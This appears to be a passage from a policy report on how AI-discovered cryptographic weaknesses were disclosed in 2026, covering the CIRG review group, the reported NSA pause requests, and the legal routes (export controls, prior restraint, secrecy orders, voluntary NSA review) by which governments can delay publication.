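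The toy figures leave out factors that make the real attack require far too many operations to be practical. CIRG estimated that even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The standards also reach higher security levels by increasing *k* while keeping *n* at 256, whereas the attack gains most when *n* increases. But CIRG expected others to improve the attack soon, and did not know whether the improvements would make it any more practical.

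CIRG lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of the University of California San Diego and Phong Nguyen of the French institute Inria. Most work at universities, and a few work in industry. They serve in a personal capacity, so their employers have not endorsed the group's conclusions. The group advises on how to disclose a break, communicate with the people affected and make systems more resilient.

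CIRG's independence from Anthropic, whose work it first reviewed, became an issue almost immediately. Steve Weis, who announced the group online, works at Anthropic, and his post set off speculation that the company had broken something important. Otto (2026) reports in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that Weis then said CIRG was independent and not an Anthropic group. Otto also notes that the group had not explained how it would choose incidents or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

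#### CIRG's advice

CIRG did not recommend redacting the lattice results. It welcomed this kind of research by AI laboratories, as long as they disclosed the results responsibly. It also told organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography. A quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack would need, so delaying the move would leave people with weaker protection.

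It advised organisations adopting the new standards to choose the highest security level their products could support. It also encouraged them to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both, and to design systems that could quickly replace a broken scheme. It urged NIST to standardise a wider range of schemes, even if some were less efficient.

CIRG advised AI companies to share their failures as well as their successes, saying what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems using ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating structure. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems were secure. But a failed search is reassuring only if the searchers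 tried hard, and outsiders can't judge that without a record of the effort.

#### CIRG and the NSABB

CIRG resembles the NSABB in some ways. Both brought outside experts in before publication, and neither could order anyone to do anything. They differed more in how they came to see the work and what they had to judge:

| | NSABB and the H5N1 papers | CIRG and the lattice results |
|---|---|---|
| How the experts saw the work | NIH staff referred two manuscripts | Anthropic chose to show it to several members |
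| Time taken | Five and a half weeks before the first advice | Two weeks from preview to public statement |
| What they had to judge | Whether somebody could misuse the methods, and whether publication would help public health | Whether the attack threatened systems in use, and how their users should respond |
| Advice | Remove the methods, then publish both papers in full | Continue the move to post-quantum cryptography, with extra precautions |
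| Power | The government passed on the advice as a request, and had also funded the research | Advice only, with no funder behind it |

CIRG can review a finding only if it is invited to. No funder was required to refer Anthropic's work to it, and the company could have published the results without showing them to anyone first.

CIRG was probably better placed to judge the work. The NSABB had to rely on experiments with a few ferrets, whereas CIRG's members could estimate the cost of an attack directly, after using AI models to help optimise it. Reviewers without access to good models would have found this harder to do in two weeks.

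But the lattice attack was so impractical that there was little reason to withhold it. An attack that a government could afford to carry out within a year would be a harder test. CIRG would then have to estimate how quickly attackers could find the method themselves and how long everyone else would need to change their systems. Its members know more about the technical questions than about what intelligence agencies can do.

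CIRG also has less influence than a standards body. GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) compares CIRG's advice with NIST's 2022 decision to retire SHA-1, an older hash function. NIST set 2030 as the target for phasing it out, and companies supplying cryptographic products to the federal government had to allow time for NIST's programme to validate their updates. CIRG can recommend a similar change, but it has no validation programme to back up its advice.

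### December: two companies withhold their methods

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography already in use, the kind Anthropic had worried about in July. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. Both companies told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

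The companies said that the flaws were in the mathematics itself, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. Both moved up the replacement of their own vulnerable systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The earlier date was useful advice for defenders, who could start replacing their own systems without knowing the attack.

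It also gave other researchers an idea of where to look. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). These two families of encryption protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. Prince said his company, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had been briefed but could not share all the details. So a specialist had only a short list of likely targets to check, even though neither company had named an algorithm.

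Outsiders could not check the claims. The joint statement included no hash commitment or zero-knowledge proof, so readers had to trust the companies, the government and the few organisations briefed on the findings. Two companies finding weaknesses separately is some corroboration, and a government is unlikely to tell the operators of its most sensitive networks to hurry without good reason, but neither fact shows how serious the weaknesses are.

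The government's early involvement may have helped with the unilateralist's curse. Two competitors with similar secrets may not know about each other's work, and either could publish without realising that the other had chosen to wait. If both report to the same body, it can tell each about the other. Neither company has said when it learned of the other's work, so it is unclear whether the government told them.

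### The NSA's requests

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, publicly urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. The companies have confirmed that they reported their findings to the government and discussed disclosure with it. Almost everything else known about the NSA's role comes from anonymous sources.

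The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

In a Reuters report, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two sources said that Google had also brought its cryptography research to a near standstill in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If so, Anthropic showed CIRG the lattice results after the pause began, which is possible if it had already finished that work or if the pause covered only other projects.

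However, VandeHei (2026) writes in an Axios column, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that it is unclear whether all the laboratories paused as the Trump administration had requested. He also reports that the administration examined unreleased AI models more closely than the public knew and had "rejected or pulled back" several, but he does not name the models or give the reasons. A user of the forum LessWrong reposted the column in full (interstice, 2026).

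According to Reuters' sources, the NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules and had shared its proposals with AI companies. The rules might require people in the industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. They might also limit how commercial users could use AI models to find weaknesses, and require companies to give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

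Giving the NSA a first look would let it see findings that no journal or funder had handled. The agency has experts who can judge them, and it could combine reports from several companies. But it has a conflict of interest, since a weakness that endangers the public may also help it read other countries' messages. NIH had a milder conflict when it managed a board that reviewed research it had funded. In December the NSA publicly urged its own side to replace weak encryption, which suggests that it put defence first in this case. Outsiders could not tell if it made the opposite choice about another weakness and kept quiet.

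OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide that it should determine "who sees what when" in such work. But the joint statement announced no pause and warned against slowing legitimate research.

### Should the research itself slow down?

The first argument for a pause is the risk of theft. According to VandeHei, some US intelligence officials feared that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies had told the government that they had not cracked encryption but might plausibly do so with enough computing power. Each new result would give a thief more to steal while banks, websites and government agencies still depended on the old encryption systems.

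A pause could also prevent accidental disclosure, because researchers cannot leak a method they have not found. Companies would not have to decide which customers to warn about it. Anthropic left thousands of unpublished files open to the public in March, so it would be unwise to assume that a laboratory can keep every secret.

But a pause leaves the models in place, and a thief who stole one capable of finding the attack wouldn't need the researchers' notes. The pause would still keep the thief from using the notes as a shortcut, though better security around the models would address both risks.

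Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants caution about disclosure without a slowdown in research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports early coordination among laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers when a discovery threatens systems in use. Goldwasser accepts that defenders may need time before the discovery becomes public. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open research and attempted attacks, and that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories.

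Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article discloses. The companies that quoted her argument against slowing research also have a commercial interest in continuing it. Neither interest makes the argument wrong. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, made a similar point to Reuters, predicting that foreign AI companies would do the work that Americans could not.

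One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the lead in cryptanalysis may differ from the general lead in AI, and a foreign laboratory with a capable model still has to decide to use it for cryptanalysis.

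The value of a pause probably depends on what its supporters do with the time. A short pause makes the most sense, giving the companies time to secure their models and warn the people who must replace vulnerable systems. A long pause would also stop the search for flaws in the replacements. CIRG wants that search to continue because organisations will soon rely on the new standards for many years.

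The flu researchers' 2012 moratorium covered a small field whose leading members had agreed to it. The reported 2026 pause covers three American companies that are competing with laboratories elsewhere. Without similar restraint abroad, the pause seems unlikely to prevent a discovery for long.

### Reviews inside companies and at conferences

A company can review its own findings before anyone else. It employs the researchers, can restrict access to the results and can stop a paper from being released. It also has the model that produced the finding, which may be the best tool for checking it.

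A company may still lack the necessary expertise, as Anthropic's experience with AES shows, and its commercial interests may influence the decision. Even a perfect internal review binds only one company, so each competitor that finds the same weakness has to make its own decision, which adds to *n* in the formula.

Academic conferences review many AI and security papers, but usually too late to stop a finding from becoming public. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, lets its reviewers send a paper to separate ethics reviewers, who advise the conference's organisers. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, asks authors to discuss the ethics of their research and can reject a paper on those grounds. The risk of rejection gives researchers a reason to contact a software company before they submit a paper describing an attack on its product. But authors can usually post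 a preprint before the conference decides, and a rejection does not remove it.

### Who is left out?

Review before publication protects the public only if the people who make dangerous findings take part. If ten of the 20 groups in the earlier example send their work to a reviewer who never makes a mistake, and the other ten decide alone, there is still a 40% chance that at least one of the second ten wrongly publishes.

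Small groups can make such findings too, since a well-funded university group could afford the computing the HAWK attack needed. Such a group may not know anyone at the NSA or in CIRG. CIRG invites emails from people who want to contribute, but has not explained how an outsider can ask it to review a finding.

AI companies can restrict their models so that fewer outsiders make dangerous discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could also hinder academics who test whether a system is safe. In July, Anthropic worked with ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers that other researchers can use to measure how well AI models attack them. Researchers who can no longer run such tests would have to rely more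 on the companies' own results. A user determined to find an attack could also switch to an open-weight model.

Security clearances would also exclude many people inside the companies. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve important research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once the government classified it. Experts who left would take their knowledge with them, possibly to a laboratory that didn't have to show its findings to the NSA first.

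Organisations that have to repair the damage may also not receive the preview. On 28 November, as rumours of a breakthrough spread, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told customers it had seen no specific information about an immediate practical threat. It could comment only on public research and rumours. Cloudflare received a briefing, but thousands of smaller companies that use the same encryption had to wait for the general warning. A preview that included them all would not stay confidential for long.

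Foreign laboratories have even less reason to consult an American agency. A Chinese company that found a serious weakness would be very unlikely to show it to the NSA first, and a European university might not want to either. CIRG could be more acceptable to some of them because it has no formal tie to a government and has members in France, Germany, Switzerland and Singapore. None of its 21 members, however, lists an affiliation with an institution in mainland China.

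## Can a government require review before posting?

Governments can require review before posting, but mostly for people who have signed an agreement or want to send certain listed technologies abroad. No general US law requires researchers to show the government an unclassified paper before posting it, and the courts would probably strike down a broad law of this kind.

| Legal route | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Does posting the paper avoid it? |
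|---|---|---|---|
| EU export control | Anyone sending listed technology out of the EU | Making the technology available abroad | Probably not, unless the work is basic research |
| US export control | Anyone exporting controlled technology | Sending or showing unpublished technology to foreigners | Yes, for nearly all papers |
| Court order | The publisher or author named in it | A government lawsuit before publication | Yes, if the government finds out too late |
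| Contract or security clearance | The person who signed | Writing about the subjects it covers | No, and the author can face penalties |
| Invention secrecy order | Patent applicants | An application for a US patent | Yes, if the author never applies |
| US framework for AI models, 2026 | AI developers who take part | The planned release of a powerful model | It does not cover papers |

### The Dutch export licence

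The American dispute over H5N1 surprised the Dutch government. Officials saw an export licence as their only tool, according to a Dutch presentation on the website of UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that the health minister told parliament on 7 March 2012 that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit.

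Fouchier regarded the Dutch export licence requirement as censorship and did not want to set a precedent. He considered sending the paper to *Science* without permission, according to GBH's *Bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) puts the possible penalty for doing so at six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. Fouchier applied under protest on 24 April and received an unconditional licence three days later.

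The government relied on EU rules for dual-use exports. These cover listed goods and "technology", meaning specific information needed to develop, produce or use those goods. H5N1 was on the list. The rules exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, which they define as work done mainly to gain new knowledge and not primarily for a specific practical aim.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus Medical Center, took the government to court and claimed both exemptions. Charatsis describes both sides' arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*. Fouchier said he wanted to understand the genetics of airborne spread, using methods that had been in the scientific literature since 2000. The foreign ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical aims and that the known methods had produced new results.

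In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem agreed with the ministry. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that judges should interpret the exemptions strictly, because the rules exist to stop the spread of weapons. The court accepted that licensing could delay science but gave security priority. It also held that scientists had no right to decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013).

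An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled this ruling in mid-2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and could gain nothing more from the case, so the lower court should not have heard it. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government had been right to demand a licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that people generally assumed the old requirement still applied. A scientist who wanted to challenge it would have to go to court before applying for a licence, or after a refusal.

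The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had suggested a permanent commission to advise scientists on such questions. The government turned this down in October 2014, saying its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted the decision, and van der Bruggen pointed out that neither office was independent of the government.

### Does an upload count as an export?

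Fouchier was sending a manuscript to an American journal, so the export and its destination were easy to identify. They are less clear when a paper is posted online. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though the paper might be available worldwide within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had addressed this.

The current EU definition of an export is broad enough to include a preprint. According to *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), it includes making listed technology available electronically to people outside the EU, and whoever decides to do so is the exporter. An author in Rotterdam who uploads a paper containing listed technology to arXiv is therefore exporting it, and using a European server would not change that if people outside the EU could open the page. The public-domain exemption covers technology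 that has already been made available, so it would be hard to claim for a first upload. The author would instead have to show that the work was basic research.

The rules apply mainly to technologies on the list. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that the 2013 ruling would not affect his planned work on H7N9, another bird flu, because the list did not mention it. To be covered, a capability finding would also have to concern a listed technology, unless a government used its separate powers over unlisted items. If the rules did cover an attack on a cipher, its author would have little basis for avoiding them under the Haarlem court's reasoning, because breaking a cipher is at least as practical a goal as making a virus airborne.

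Licensing papers would also create a lot of work. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year containing information on listed pathogens. Charatsis adds that a single paper might need several licences if its editor and reviewers lived in different countries outside the EU.

### Why US export rules let most papers through

Unclassified technology is not subject to the US Commerce Department's export rules once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further spread, according to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (text in force in August 2026). Posting it on a public website is one of the listed ways to make it available. Sending a manuscript to co-authors, journal editors or reviewers also counts if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

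The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024) also excludes the results of fundamental research from export controls if the researcher intends to publish them. Because this exclusion applies before the first upload, it protects most researchers from the argument that a finding is still unpublished at that point, so uploading it could be an illegal export.

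"Fundamental" research in US law is broader than "basic" research in EU law. Charatsis explains that the US category includes applied research and even company research, if the researchers are free to publish. This is probably why the US government did not demand an export licence for either H5N1 paper.

The exclusion for published information has two exceptions, and neither is aimed at ordinary papers. Some encryption software remains subject to export controls after publication unless its source code meets further conditions. Computer files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame also remain controlled. An author who attaches encryption software to a preprint may have to follow rules that do not apply to the text.

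Export controls can make redaction harder than full publication. A withheld method doesn't qualify for the exclusion for published work, and if the authors don't intend to publish it later, it doesn't qualify for the fundamental research exclusion either. Sharing it with vetted researchers abroad could require a licence if the technology is on the control list, whereas posting it for everyone would not. Export controls hindered managed access to the H5N1 methods in 2012. A government that wanted authors to use managed access could issue one general licence for approved schemes.

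### Can a court stop publication?

The US government could ask a court for a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, to stop a paper that export rules do not cover. The Supreme Court has made these bans very hard to get. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government won a temporary ban that stopped a magazine from printing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that the article was based on public sources and that the ban ended after a newspaper published similar information.

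In that case, a trial judge stopped an article on hydrogen bombs under a specific law that made its contents secret. No higher court decided whether the judge was right or whether the law was constitutional. There is no similar law for AI, viruses or cryptography in general, although an older law forbids publishing information about diplomatic codes. So the government would have a weaker case against a preprint on most of these subjects.

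In the early 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The State Department first told him that both needed an arms-export licence, then dropped its claim over the paper. He sued in 1995. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

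The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion is not binding precedent. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules on publishing encryption source code. A judge dismissed the rest of the lawsuit in 2003, after officials gave assurances about how they would apply the new rules.

It is therefore uncertain whether Congress could make authors submit papers for review. If the panel was right, a law would need at least clear criteria, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. arXiv receives more than 40,000 submissions a month, so officials could meet a short deadline only if the law covered a very small share of them.

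A court can ban a publication in advance only if the government knows it is planned. Officials knew about Morland's article before it went to print. If an author posts a paper without telling anyone, the government can't ask a judge to block it until people can already read it.

### Contracts and secrecy orders

The US government has much firmer power to require review from people who have agreed to it. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a contract that required Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, to show the agency his writing before publication. Snepp had to give up the profits from a book he had published without permission, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

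Someone who has agreed to prior review would break the agreement by posting a preprint without that review. Guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) explained that publishing without a clearance required by an Energy Department grant was not an export offence but could be punished under other laws. The security clearances that the NSA was reportedly considering in 2026 could similarly bind many people at AI companies, but not outsiders who had never signed an agreement.

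Apart from nuclear weapons data, US officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They usually can't classify a company's privately funded discovery unless the company has agreed to give the government some control over it.

The government can also restrict private work through a 1951 patent law, which requires the Patent Office to keep an invention secret if a defence agency asks it to. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a 1978 secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee. Davida could have faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for explaining the device's principles to anyone except federal agents. Officials withdrew the order about two months later, after protests and wide press coverage.

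An author can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Even an applicant may have published before the order arrives. Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* recounts one such case. In July 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of Israel's Weizmann Institute applied for a US patent on a way to prove identity with zero-knowledge proofs, the same general technique that Google used 40 years later to hide its quantum circuits. The Army asked for a secrecy order, which came the following January. By then the researchers had presented the work at conferences in the United States and elsewhere. American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA, and officials rescinded the order within two days.

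### The NSA's voluntary review

Cryptographers have tried government review before publication. The scheme grew out of a 1977 dispute in which an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that papers at an upcoming symposium might break arms-export law. The agency said the employee had acted alone, and the symposium went ahead. But the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said open publication harmed the agency's work and warned that the NSA might seek a new law if researchers would not agree to some limits.

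A study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel looked for a compromise. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the agency needed. In 1981 they proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when submitting them to a journal. The agency could suggest cuts or a delay. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, but neither authors nor journals had to comply.

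Davida was the only member to vote against the plan. He feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and thought that businesses' poor protection against electronic spying was a greater danger than open research. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the NSA had hoped the group would recommend legal restraints instead of a voluntary scheme.

Researchers did submit papers for the NSA's voluntary review. By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 35 papers by Landau's count, or 46 by Wallerstein's, and had raised concerns about two. By early 1988 it had received more than 500. It would say only that it had asked for changes to "a small number", but at least one researcher had decided not to publish after a request. The review could therefore occasionally keep a paper from being published, although nobody outside the NSA could tell whether it had chosen the right ones.

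Wallerstein thought cryptography was unusually well suited to this approach. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also had the expertise to judge the papers. AI research today has far more researchers and produces far more papers.

The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published before it could reply, because its review ran at the same time as the journal's. Preprints make this much more likely. A journal usually took months to publish, which gave the agency time, but an author who sends a paper to the NSA and arXiv on the same day may see it online the next day.

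The scheme began as a two-year experiment, but the National Research Council reported that it was still in effect in 1996. It is unclear when it stopped or whether anyone formally ended it.

### Power over AI models

The US government has gained more influence over AI models than it has over papers about them. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Reddy (2026) explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that developers may ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify and, if it is, can give the government access up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony for that draft at a few hours' notice, reportedly after calls from technology leaders.

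On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. While they were withdrawn, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

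Critics argue that the voluntary framework is now a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June withdrawal arbitrary and suggests that the administration's long feud with Anthropic mattered more than any fear of the model. Either way, companies now know that the government may block their products if they refuse a voluntary request.

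The same power would not let the government withdraw a paper. The Commerce Department's export rules exclude published information. A preprint that anyone can download counts as published, while Anthropic's models did not because the company kept their weights private and controlled who could use them. To order a preprint taken down, the department would have to get around its own exclusion and then defend a ban on speech in court. The First Amendment clearly protects research papers, though how far it applies to AI models is unsettled.

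Open-weight models are a harder case because a developer who lets anyone download and redistribute the weights appears to have published software. The exclusion might therefore cover the model as well as the paper describing it.

The framework also depends on what a model can do, but a dangerous paper might describe an attack found by a weaker model or by a person. Anthropic could switch its models back on after three weeks, so a mistaken order did limited damage, but a mistaken decision to allow a paper would be permanent. That gives the government a reason to want to see papers earlier, but not the legal power to demand it.

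Government power over models can still affect papers indirectly. A company that wants to release its next model without trouble has a good reason to show officials a dangerous finding first. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so before their December announcement, though it is impossible to tell how much the events of June influenced them. A university group that uses an open-weight model does not face this pressure.

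### Authors and servers abroad

A government can punish an author within its borders wherever the server is, but it has much less power over an author abroad. The Netherlands could require Fouchier to get a licence because he worked in Rotterdam. Kawaoka, whose laboratory was in Wisconsin, published a similar paper without one.

Licence requirements could differ even within the EU. Erasmus argued that no other member state would have required a licence, which the Haarlem court dismissed as hypothetical. But Charatsis notes that Germany and the UK, then still a member, distinguished mainly between proprietary research and research open to the public. A team in either country might not have needed a licence.

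The US secrecy order on zero-knowledge proofs shows how hard it is to control foreign authors. Feige, Fiat and Shamir did the work in Israel with Israeli money. The US government told them to warn every American who knew about the work of the penalties for disclosing it, and to report every foreigner who knew. Officials later said they dropped the order because the authors were not US citizens.

Under US export rules, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can require a licence even for a foreign product made directly from certain US technology or software. In theory, the government might try to extend this rule to a discovery that a foreign researcher made with an American AI model. The exclusion for published information would still be an obstacle, and BIS would have little power over a researcher with no ties to the United States.

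Google had consulted the US government before withholding its quantum circuits, but the consultation did not bind Schrottenloher in France. The French authorities might have been able to stop him from posting his own version, but only if they knew about it in advance, the EU list covered the method, and the method did not count as basic research.

arXiv is an American organisation, so a US court could order it to remove a paper, subject to the same free-speech limits that protect a magazine. Other governments would find this harder. An American author could also post on a foreign server such as Zenodo, which the European physics laboratory CERN runs. This would put the server beyond the easy reach of a US court, but the author would still have to obey any American contract or clearance.

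Governments could close some of these gaps together. Many already coordinate their export lists through bodies such as the Australia Group, which does not include China. Charatsis explains that the exemptions for basic research and public information also come from these international arrangements. To require licences for preprints, members would therefore have to narrow exemptions that their scientists use every day.
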